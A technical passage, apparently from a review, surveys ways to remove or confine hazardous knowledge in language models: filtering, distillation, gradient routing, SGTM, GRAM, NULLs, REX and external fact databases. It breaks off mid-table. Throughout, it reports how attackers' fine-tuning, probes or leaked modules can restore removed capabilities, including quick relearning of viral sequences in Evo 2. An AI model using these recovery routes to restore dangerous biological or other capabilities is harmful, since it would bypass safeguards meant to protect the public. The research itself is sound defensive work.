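Unlearning methods mostly train a model to behave as if it lacked the knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested whether perfecting that behaviour would also remove the knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A model with random initial weights, also trained to copy the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did, so the formerly bilingual model's advantage must have come from what remained in its weights.

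A developer doesn't normally have an oracle, but an unlearned model can stand in for one. The developer trains a new model to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs, which is called distillation. The new model learns what the unlearned model still does well, but mostly doesn't acquire the abilities that unlearning only suppressed. The researchers tried this on Korean and on arithmetic, where they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. The distilled models relearned the missing ability much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and sometimes almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. Because multiplication is a skill, and one closely related to addition, the arithmetic result is modest evidence that a developer can remove more than facts, though these models had only about 100 million weights.

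Because training a fresh model is expensive, Lee and colleagues also developed a compromise. They partly scramble the unlearned model's weights and then repair the damage by distillation. If *θ* is the unlearned model's weights and *N* is random noise, the scrambled weights are

(1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*,

where *α* sets how much of the original to discard and *β* sets the strength of the noise. At *α* = 0 nothing changes, and at *α* = 1 nothing of the old model is left. A higher *α* makes the removal more durable but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computing power.

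That is still most of the cost of a new model. The method mainly saves on labelling, because it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it. It makes most sense for companies that already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, because they can apply unlearning to the large model first at little extra cost.

The results on WMDP were less impressive. Scrambling and distilling a model with two billion weights made relearning slower, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by nearly 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers blame too little training, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original developer had used. That's plausible, but testing it would take a much larger run.

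### What a filter misses

How durable filtering is depends on whether the filter catches the relevant text, and hazardous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard a long article because of one paragraph or keep the paragraph along with the article. Models can learn from the small amounts of text that a filter misses. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through its English training pages.

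Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. As a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They tested two methods. Loss masking leaves the medical words in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal uses the same masking and also replaces the words with a placeholder, so they never appear in the input.

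Token filtering could remove far more medical ability than document filtering, and it harmed biology ability less for the same medical loss. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The effect of both methods grew with model size.

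Filtering also withstood fine-tuning better than RMU did, but the margin depended on the type of filter. For the largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much. The latter is far smaller than the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues reported for document filtering. It's hard to say why, because the experiments used different models, unlearning methods and measures of recovery. One possible reason is that medicine is a much broader subject than dual-use virology, and more of it survives in documents that a filter lets through. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to undo either filtering or RMU, though the decline was steeper for RMU.

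Which tokens a filter should remove depends on context. The word "virus", for example, can belong to medicine or to computer security. The researchers produced their first labels with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. They used these labels to train a small classifier that reads the text in both directions. The classifier still made mistakes, and filtering was sensitive to them. A developer can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold, which removes more harmless tokens but misses fewer medical ones. With a lower threshold and enough pre-training, even a poor classifier worked well as a filter.

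A model that has never learned a subject still has to recognise it, either to refuse a request or to pass it to a restricted tool. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. But filtering made it harder for models to tell branches of medicine apart, such as neurology and infectious disease. If a tool's owner wants to give virologists and toxicologists different permissions, something other than the filtered model should probably sort the requests.

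Even a perfect filter can't remove what a model can infer from the remaining text. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris, although no training document did. This resembles reconstructing the forbidden concept of a tiger from its permitted features, except that the model does it during training. Such inference was unreliable at the time, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns, but today's models are far more capable. Loss masking raises the same concern, because a model that still reads the medical words may work out some of their meaning from context.

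### Why filtering failed in a biological model

Evo 2, the DNA model, was also trained on filtered data. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes plants, animals and people. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used a set of tests they call BioRiskEval to check how well the filtering worked.

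They fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses from a single genus, a group of closely related species, but held one species back. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one processor, the model predicted the held-back species' sequences about as well as the kind of harmless sequences it had originally trained on. The result was much weaker when they held back a whole genus and trained on other genera from the same family. In one family, 1,000 steps reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, by about 20%, which was still worse than on harmless sequences. In the other family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. The 50-step figure therefore applies only when the attacker has data on very close relatives.

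Filtering seems to have left some of the knowledge in Evo 2's weights. When the researchers used the model's outputs to rank the effects of mutations in viruses, the correlation with laboratory measurements was only 0.034. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that makes predictions from a model's activations, and the correlation rose to about 0.16 without any change to the weights. That is comparable to the result for a model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses. The correlation was 0.46 for a probe that predicted how dangerous different influenza strains are.

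A good part of that signal came from the examples used to train the probe, not from Evo 2. As a control, Wei and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to a language model that had not trained on DNA sequences. Their figures imply that it did about two-thirds as well as Evo 2 on mutations and more than half as well on influenza. The rest of the signal presumably came from the sequences that Evo 2's developers kept. Viruses use the same genetic code as their hosts, and a model that learns how mutations affect proteins in general will learn something about viral proteins too. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, add that a correlation of around 0.2 for mutations is far too low for reliable misuse.

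Filtering probably held up so much better in *Deep Ignorance* for several reasons. A model can't guess many of the facts in a virology paper from other papers, whereas related viruses have similar sequences because they share ancestors. The text needed to undo a language filter may be expensive to collect, but public databases contain more than ten million sequences from viruses that infect people. The tests also differed, since *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions while the 50-step result is about predicting sequences, which is easier to improve and less useful to an attacker. In the influenza test, fine-tuning quickly made Evo 2 better at predicting sequences, but the probe's estimates of danger barely improved.

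Evo 2 also shows a gap in Shah and colleagues' definition of complete removal, which only compares the effort of restoring a capability with the effort of creating it. A filtered model automatically meets that definition for anything the filter caught and the model can't infer. But if creating the capability takes only 50 steps and free data, meeting the definition offers no protection. It therefore seems safer to keep the most capable biological models on a server than to release filtered versions.

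### Making the knowledge harder to learn

In preemptive unlearning, the developer tries to prepare a model before release so that later fine-tuning on a forbidden topic has little effect, whether or not the model already knows anything about the topic.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, base their method on how fine-tuning works. The training algorithm changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the error. If the gradient is close to zero, the weight barely moves. Many of the weights feed into gates, units that let a signal through or hold it back depending on their input *u*. The gradient for the weights of a gate is

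*c* · *φ*′(*u*) · *h*,

where *h* is the signal coming into the layer, *c* combines the effects of the rest of the network, and *φ*′(*u*) is the slope of the gate's response. That slope is almost zero when *u* is strongly negative, so a gate in that state learns very little.

The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on sample text about the forbidden topic and records which gates' inputs rise. An attacker's training would probably use these gates. The developer then trains the original model to keep the inputs to those gates strongly negative on such text, while preserving its other abilities.

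How well this works depends on the model and on whether the developer has the same text as the attacker. In tests on TOFU where their texts differed, the highest extraction score an attacker could reach without ruining a one-billion-weight Llama model was 28% with the defence and 50% without it. For Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model in the study, the score was 98.4% with the defence and 98.5% without it. When the texts were identical, which developers can't count on, the defence halved the Qwen model's score midway through the attack, from 91% to 45%, but the attacker still reached 96% at some point.

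The researchers also used the method to remove existing knowledge and tested it on WMDP. Near the end of a 150-step attack, the treated model answered 34.1% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 34.8% for RMU and 65.4% for the untreated model. The treated model scored only 0.7 percentage points lower than RMU, and the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models ran for more than sixty times as many steps. On TOFU, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their defended model started with a lower score than the models it was compared with and that the gap narrowed during the attack, so the results don't establish that it learned more slowly throughout.

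They also used one learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, for all the attacks on a given TOFU model. A real attacker can try many, as Deeb and Roger did against an earlier method designed to resist fine-tuning. Their retraining restored accuracy to the original model's level.

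## Confining the knowledge to removable parts of the model

A developer can let the model learn a hazardous subject but steer most of that knowledge into a removable module, instead of filtering the subject out of the training data. The developer can then delete the module and publish the rest of the model, or keep the complete model on a server and switch the module on only for approved users. One training run produces both versions, and approved users get a model that learned the subject in pre-training and doesn't have to look it up.

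### When a module works like a revocable tool

A module works like a revocable tool as long as it stays on the developer's server. When an approved virologist sends questions to the hosted model, the developer's software runs the model with the virology module switched on. If the developer withdraws permission, the software runs the model with the module off for that account. The virologist keeps the earlier answers but never had a copy of the module.

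The developer cannot recall the module, just as it cannot recall other published weights, once a thief has taken a copy or a customer has received one to run on their own machines. A leak does the most damage when the rest of the model is already public, because anyone can then combine the two. The module may also be a small file. In one experiment described below, each module had 49 million weights and belonged to a model with about 800 million.

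A module can't easily run on a different machine from the model that uses it, as a database can. It exchanges signals with the rest of the network at many layers for every token, which would be very slow over the internet. Approved users therefore need a hosted version of the whole model, even if anyone can download the public part.

### Steering what each weight learns

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control which examples change which weights. The training algorithm finds each weight's gradient by working backwards through the network from the error in the prediction. Gradient routing multiplies the signal on each connection by a number, *α*, that depends on the example. If unit *v* feeds into several units *u*, the signal that reaches *v* is

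signal(*v*) = Σ *α*(*v*, *u*) · signal(*u*) · ∂*u*/∂*v*,

where the sum runs over those units. Setting every *α* to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting an *α* to 0 blocks that connection, so the weights behind it learn nothing through it from that example. This changes only the learning step, and the model can still use all its weights to make the prediction.

To remove a model's knowledge of a subject, Cloud and colleagues add new units to certain layers, train the model so that text on the subject mainly changes those units, and then delete them. A short round of fine-tuning on other text repairs any damage from the deletion.

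Like filtering, this method requires the developer to label hazardous text, but it may also remove knowledge from hazardous text that the developer fails to label. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights and routed only the word "California" to one reserved position in its internal signals. After training, the words most closely aligned with that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed there. They call this effect absorption. If absorption also works for hazardous subjects, the module will hold most of what the model learns from unlabelled hazardous documents, and deleting the module will remove that knowledge.

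### SGTM and mislabelled text

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested absorption with an improved version of the method, called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). They reserved a small share of each layer for the subject they wanted to remove and sorted the training text into three groups:

| Training text | Weights active in the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
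| Labelled as hazardous | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as general | General weights only | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

During training, the developer switches off the reserved weights on general text, so the rest of the network learns to process that text without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left some of the Spanish text unlabelled to imitate a classifier's mistakes. To measure how much of it leaked into the general weights, they compared the model with ordinary models trained on English and known amounts of Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the SGTM model learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model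 would from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% had leaked. Under filtering, all of the missed text counts as leakage, because the model trains on it normally. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

The second experiment used a real classifier, which mislabelled some articles. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology. They compared SGTM with two data filters, one that removed only articles classified as biology and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general ability, the SGTM model was worse at biology than the models trained with either filter. It also kept some knowledge of the neighbouring subjects that the strict filter removed. However, SGTM slowed learning by the equivalent of about 5% of the computing power.

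The removal was about as durable as filtering. When fine-tuned on a mixture that was half biology, the SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 steps to reach the level of an unfiltered model. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and the model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, took 50. Some of the SGTM model's resistance may come from its slightly lower general ability. When the researchers stopped a weakly filtered model's training early so that it matched the SGTM model on general text, the two relearned biology at about the same pace in the later stages of fine-tuning.

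These models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. Biology also made up nearly 4% of the training text, probably a much larger share than hazardous material would.

### GRAM: one model with several modules

A hospital, a nuclear laboratory and a security company need different capabilities, and a single removable part can't give each of them only the ones it needs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which gives a model several modules that a developer can switch on or off independently. The research took place at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

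GRAM adds a small group of units for each hazardous domain to every layer of the network. The output of each expanded section is the sum of the general part and whichever modules are on:

output = *E*₁(input) + *m*₂*E*₂(input) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(input),

where *E*₁ is the general part, the other *E*s are modules, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

During training on virology text, the general weights and the virology module make predictions together, while the other modules stay off. The virology module learns from every virology batch. In Anthropic's short description, the general weights are frozen during this step, but in the main experiment they also learned from about half of the virology batches. In a test on children's stories, letting the general weights learn from every batch made the model better at topics it was meant to keep, but deleting a module then removed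 much less knowledge.

The general weights are active and updated on every batch of general text. In the main experiment, a randomly chosen module was also active for a fifth of these batches, so that the model would work equally well with modules on or off. Switching a module on made the model worse at general text if no module had been active on these batches. If one was always active, the general weights came to depend on the modules and performed badly without them.

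#### The compute ratio

The researchers measured ability with a compute ratio, which compares each model with a baseline model trained normally on all the data. Suppose that the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and that by step 6,000 it predicts virology text as well as a GRAM model does with its virology module deleted. The GRAM model's compute ratio on virology is then 0.6. In general,

compute ratio = *s*(model's error) / *s*(baseline's final error),

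where *s* is the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given error. To calculate *s*, the researchers fit a curve to the baseline's progress and read it backwards. A ratio of 1 means that the model matches the fully trained baseline, and a model that learned more than the baseline can score above 1.

They use this ratio because a small reduction in error late in training can take as much computing power as a large one did at the start.

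The children's stories gave these average ratios, with four of the 48 topics standing in for hazardous domains:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

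Even models that had never seen a topic scored 0.78 on it, because children's stories are so similar. A ratio for a removed domain is therefore hard to interpret without a filtered model for comparison. Roland and colleagues also gave the GRAM model the opening of a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his house. With the module for alien stories on, he finds a small glowing alien, and with it off, he finds tiny robots working in the fields. The model still wrote a coherent story but replaced the alien with material from other topics.

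#### Filtering, LoRA and MaxEnt compared

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Because each of the four modules can be switched on or off, a single GRAM run yields 2⁴ = 16 configurations, while filtering would need 16 runs. The experiment compared five configurations, so filtering used five times as much computing power as GRAM.

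LoRA adapters, where the name stands for low-rank adaptation, are another kind of removable module. Instead of changing a large grid of weights *W*, the developer freezes it and trains two thin grids, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

*W* + *BA*.

In this experiment, the researchers trained a general model on filtered data, froze it and trained one adapter for each domain. Each adapter had about a tenth as many weights as the part of the network it modified. Because training an adapter never changes the frozen weights, deleting the adapter restores exactly the filtered model.

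GRAM and LoRA removed knowledge of the four domains about as well as filtering did, and an attacker's fine-tuning recovered little of it. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about text from the forbidden domain.

GRAM and LoRA differed more when several modules were on at once. The GRAM model performed the same on virology whether only the virology module was on or all four were, even though it had never trained with all four together. Combining LoRA adapters made the model worse in every category, which would be a problem for an approved user who needs access to two domains. The researchers don't yet know why GRAM does better.

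LoRA still seems more practical for a developer who needs only one module at a time. It gave similar results on the realistic data and fits the usual practice of training a model and then fine-tuning it. Its weakness is that it depends on accurate labelling, because any hazardous data the filter misses is used to train the general model.

#### Training with half the labels missing

To test this, Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million weights after hiding the labels on half the data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general. GRAM trained on it with the whole network active and learning, as SGTM does. After the researchers switched off all the modules, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, the ratio was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for the other two methods.

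This is the best argument for modules over filtering, since no filter catches everything. But the researchers hid labels at random, so the module still had labelled examples of every kind of hazardous text to learn from. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous paragraph in an otherwise harmless article or a subject nobody thought to label. Absorption may work less well on those, and Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

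#### What larger models show

The researchers repeated the main comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which help with every subject, while more of what large models learn is specific to a domain.

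Roland and colleagues point out that the ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size, and that the larger models were still better at the removed domains in absolute terms. The falling ratio therefore doesn't mean that larger models are safer. If a model becomes dangerous at a certain level of virology skill, a large model with the module deleted could exceed that level even when a small complete model does not.

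Some of the improvement in resistance to attack at larger model sizes would be expected even if the method worked no better at those sizes, because the simulated attacker always fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per domain while the training data grew with the model. The attacker's text equaled roughly a fifth of the smallest model's training data for each domain, but only about 0.2% of the largest model's. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models used about 600 times as many tokens.

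These next-token prediction scores usually track performance on practical tasks, but they don't directly measure whether someone could use the model to plan an experiment. They also don't show whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. GRAM has not been used in any production Claude model, and Anthropic says "we're not sure it ever will be".

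### NULLs: removing one source among millions

GRAM needs a separate module for each domain, which is manageable for four domains but not for millions of documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) introduces a method called NULLs, in which sources share a pool of removable units. The researchers trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles, treating each as a separate source. Every layer had 500 units that were always active and a pool of 8,000 others. A random number generator seeded with the article's title chose 100 units from the pool, so the same article always activated the same ones.

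NULLs doesn't block any learning in the shared units. A fact that appears in only one article tends to be stored in that article's own units, because training on other articles changes those units less often than the shared units. Once the article's units can predict the fact, little error is left for the shared units to learn from. Facts that appear in many articles are stored in the shared units.

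When Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's units, the model lost most facts found only in that article and kept those it shared with others, much like a model retrained without the article. Two unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. In another test, they removed the Harry Potter books as a single source. Fine-tuning on part of the text reversed the effect of an unlearning method within ten steps, while the NULLs model relearned the books at about the same pace as a model that had never seen them.

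A publisher or a privacy regulator would want the model to keep facts that several sources share, but this is a drawback for hazardous knowledge. If five articles describe the same dangerous technique, removing one leaves the technique in the model. A developer would have to group the articles into one source before training, as the researchers did with the Harry Potter books. The researchers have no solution for removal requests that don't match the original grouping.

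Releasing the weights openly creates another problem, because anyone who has them and knows an article's title can work out which units belong to that article and switch them back on. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete the units permanently. Since articles share the pool of units, that would also remove a little of what the model learned from other articles. The main tests activated the units of the most similar remaining source instead of deleting units.

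### REX: moving knowledge in a trained model

SGTM, GRAM and NULLs all have to be in place when pre-training starts, so they can't be used on existing models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, a method that moves knowledge within a finished model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. One of the models tested in the paper, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 40 layers, each with 256 experts, and uses eight experts per layer for each token.

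The procedure has five steps:

1. Expansion: In each layer, the researchers find the eight experts that the router uses much more often for hazardous text than for general text. They copy these to make new experts and weaken the originals. Comparing the two kinds of text avoids copying experts that are simply busy with everything.
2. Gradient masking: Among the experts, hazardous text changes only the new ones, and general text changes only the original ones. General text can't use the new experts during this step, so the original experts learn to manage alone. Their hazardous knowledge gets no further practice and fades.
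3. Routing losses: The researchers add penalties that teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.
4. Excision: They delete the new experts and the parts of the router that lead to them.
5. Cleanup: They apply a light round of RMU to the remaining experts, because some hazardous knowledge is still there or in parts of the network that the earlier steps never changed.

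Steps 2 and 3 take place during the same training. One of the routing penalties depends on *z*, the average share of the router's weighting that goes to the new experts. It is proportional to

max(0, *τ*ₕ − *z*) on hazardous text and max(0, *z* − *τ*ₛ) on general text,

so the model pays for a share below the minimum *τ*ₕ or above the maximum *τ*ₛ. A small share can still be enough for the router to select an expert, so another penalty pushes the new experts' scores below the cut-off on general text. Across the three models tested, the new experts' share on hazardous biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%.

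#### How much excision removes

Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% on the biology part of WMDP with the new experts attached and the rest of the network cleaned. Without those experts it scored 32.4%, not far above chance. In a control experiment on another model, Intern-S2, deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts hardly changed the score, which confirmed that the choice of experts mattered.

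If the new experts leaked, anyone with the public version could add them and restore the missing 48.4 points without any training, because the two versions differ only in those experts.

Much of the low score depends on the RMU cleanup. Excision alone left Qwen3.5 at 62.9%, while the same cleanup applied to the original model, without any new experts, brought the score down to 41.6%. Before further training, moving the knowledge first lowered the score by about nine points more than unlearning alone.

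REX also removed more general knowledge than RMU alone. It lowered the score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, from 82.4% to 77.2%, while RMU alone left it at 81.8%. Most of the loss was in biology and health. On those subjects, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after REX and 85.8% after RMU alone, a gap that a medical student using the public model would notice. On other subjects, the difference was only one point.

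#### What survives ordinary fine-tuning

The case for REX rests on its results when training continues. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. For REX, they reattached the new experts before this training and deleted them again afterward. The router kept sending related text to those experts during training, so deleting them removed much of what the model had relearned. *Safin-1.5*, an October 2026 report on a larger model system, describes the same cycle of recombining the experts for training and deleting them before deployment.

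| Qwen3.5 version | WMDP biology before fine-tuning | WMDP biology after fine-tuning | MMLU after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| RMU, the strongest of nine unlearning methods at the start | 44.1% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts attached | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| REX, fine-tuned after their deletion | 32.4% | 63.0% | 79.4% |

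The rise from 32.4% to 42.8% applies to a developer who has the new experts and trains the complete model before release. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so 63.0% is the relevant figure for open-weight models. That is well below the 78.3% for RMU, but almost exactly the score after excision and before the cleanup. Intern-S2 shows the same pattern, with 64.3% after excision alone and 64.6% after cleanup and fine-tuning. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning undid the unlearning but not the excision. The third model, Gemma 4, kept more of the benefit of its cleanup and ended at 55.7%, compared with 70.2% after excision alone.

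Since the fine-tuning text had no life-science material, these scores show how much knowledge can return by accident. Someone who deliberately trained the public model on virology papers would probably recover more.

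## Putting the knowledge or skill in an external database or tool

An external database or program, unlike a removable module, can stay under its owner's control even after someone downloads the model that calls it. That control only helps if the model can't do the task without the tool. Suppose a developer connects a database of virology papers to a model that learned virology in pre-training. The database may make the model's answers more accurate and current, but if the owner disconnects it, the model can still answer from its weights, though perhaps less accurately.

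### Retrieval and externalisation

Most systems that connect a model to documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the context, without changing the model's weights. *MemLLM* (Modarressi, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) goes further by fine-tuning an already trained model to write facts into a database as it reads and look them up later. People can inspect and edit that database, but their edits don't change what the model learned in its original training.

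A tool's result can also conflict with the model's own answer, but only if the model still has one. *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of 6,504 cases, tests whether models choose the right answer when the two conflict.

Externalisation means that the model never learns the fact and has to get it from the database. It differs from methods that leave the knowledge in the weights and restrict when the model uses it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), for example, trains a model to answer hazardous questions only when a special marker appears at the start of its reply. The developer's server inserts the marker for approved requests, and the model refuses users who paste it into their own prompts. That may work for a hosted model, but anyone who has the weights can run the model themselves and insert the marker.

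### Teaching a model to look facts up

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2026) describes limited memory language models (LMLMs), which are trained to consult a database from the start of pre-training.

The researchers first had to find the facts in the training text, about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. GPT-4o marked them in 1,000 documents. The researchers discarded the least reliable tenth of these annotations and trained a smaller model on the rest, which then marked the facts in the whole collection. Each fact has an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769. The database contains 54.6 million facts.

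They then inserted a lookup before each fact in the training text:

Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

During training, the model's error doesn't include the value inside the brackets. In symbols, the model minimises

*L* = −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token *x*ₜ, and *m*ₜ is 0 for tokens in a retrieved value and 1 for nearly all others. The model therefore learns to write "Napoleon, birth date", since those words count, but gets no practice at producing the date. When the date appears again after the brackets, the model can copy it. Rathi and Radford's loss masking also skips chosen words, but an LMLM learns what to do instead of predicting them.

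When the model writes a lookup during use, software pauses the model, finds the database entry that best matches the request, inserts the value and lets the model continue.

Zhao and colleagues trained four LMLMs, with 124 million to 382 million weights. When the largest wrote short biographies, 31.9% of its factual statements were correct, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0% for Llama 2, which has about 18 times as many weights. The LMLMs did about as well as ordinary models on tests of language understanding.

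That efficiency gives developers a reason besides safety to externalise facts. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat et al., 2025) shows that the number of facts a model can memorise depends on how many weights it has. *KARLA* (2026), which trains models to query a database that the user already owns, cites a limit of about two bits per weight. At that rate, even if the largest LMLM stored nothing else, its weights could hold only 14 bits for each fact in its database. Fourteen bits can distinguish about 16,000 possibilities, too few to specify a date within a fifty-year period.

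### Co-LMLM

The original LMLMs can store only facts that fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction, so an entry can be any short piece of text. It also replaces the model's written request with a search based on the model's activations, which are a list of numbers. When the model needs a fact, software takes the activations at that point and finds the database entry with the most similar list.

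The researchers trained versions of Co-LMLM with 135 million and 360 million weights. The database had about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, or 2.2 billion once they added educational web pages. The larger model, trained on web pages, answered 21.7% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions. An ordinary model trained on the same text answered 1.3%. Co-LMLM scored about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, both far larger commercial models.

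The change has a drawback for someone who wants to control access. The owner of an ordinary LMLM's database can read a request such as "Napoleon, birth date" and decide whether to answer it. A Co-LMLM request is a list of numbers that a person can't interpret, so the database's owner would have to judge it by the entry it matches. Fine-tuning the model may also change its activations so much that they no longer match the database well. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to update the database when that happens.

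### What the weights still contain

Both teams tested their models with the database switched off. The most useful comparison is with an ordinary model of the same size, which had every opportunity to memorise the facts:

| Model | Correct statements in biographies (FactScore) | Factual sentences completed correctly (T-REx) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million weights | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| LMLM with its database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
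| LMLM without its database | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Ordinary model, 360 million weights | 11.9% | 50.5% |
| Co-LMLM with its database | 33.3% | 54.5% |
| Co-LMLM without its database | 16.2% | 33.3% |

The biographies provide little evidence about externalisation. Without the database, the LMLM did nearly as well as the ordinary model and Co-LMLM did better, so the large drop after removing the database mostly shows how much it had added. Small models know very little about most people anyway. The sentence completions are better evidence, because without their databases, these models completed about a quarter to a third fewer than the ordinary models did. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, Co-LMLM scored 9.2% without its database, about half the ordinary model's 18.6%.

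So this training keeps some facts out of the weights, but far from all. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains, but they also ran a more direct test using the TOFU benchmark's facts about fictitious authors. A model trained normally on those facts quickly got better at predicting the answers, while a model trained with the answers masked did not. Masking therefore seems to work on the facts it covers, and much of the remaining knowledge probably comes from facts that the annotators missed or that the model could infer.

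Feldman and colleagues found that their annotation software missed 19 of 723 facts (2.6%) in extracts from 25 Wikipedia articles. If misses were independent, a fact that appeared in ten documents would have about a 23% chance of being missed at least once. A single miss probably doesn't matter much in a small model, which has to see most facts many times to remember them. A model a thousand times larger could memorise far more of the missed facts, and nobody has tested externalisation at that size.

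### Auditing a deleted fact

An external database should make it easy to remove a fact, since the owner only has to delete the entry. On TOFU, deleting the entries for 5% of the data left both kinds of limited memory model statistically indistinguishable from models that had never had those facts, with no loss of other abilities. But a single score can't show where a surviving correct answer comes from. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested the 382-million-weight LMLM in three states to find out:

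1. The database is intact and retrieval is on.
2. The fact is gone from the database and retrieval is on.
3. The fact is gone and retrieval is off.

A correct answer in the third state must come from the weights or a lucky guess. If the model answers correctly in the second state but not in the third, something else in the database must have helped.

The researchers used facts from Zhao and colleagues' database and built twelve databases of their own, with roughly 100 to 240 facts each, about countries, politicians and sports. They asked about every fact in up to six ways, such as a direct question or an unfinished sentence. Counting each wording separately, they made 12,228 deletions. Each time, they deleted the fact and any entry that stated it under other names, such as "USA" for "United States".

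With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases, or about 13 times. With retrieval on, the result depended on what else was in the database:

| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, retrieval on |
|---|---|---|
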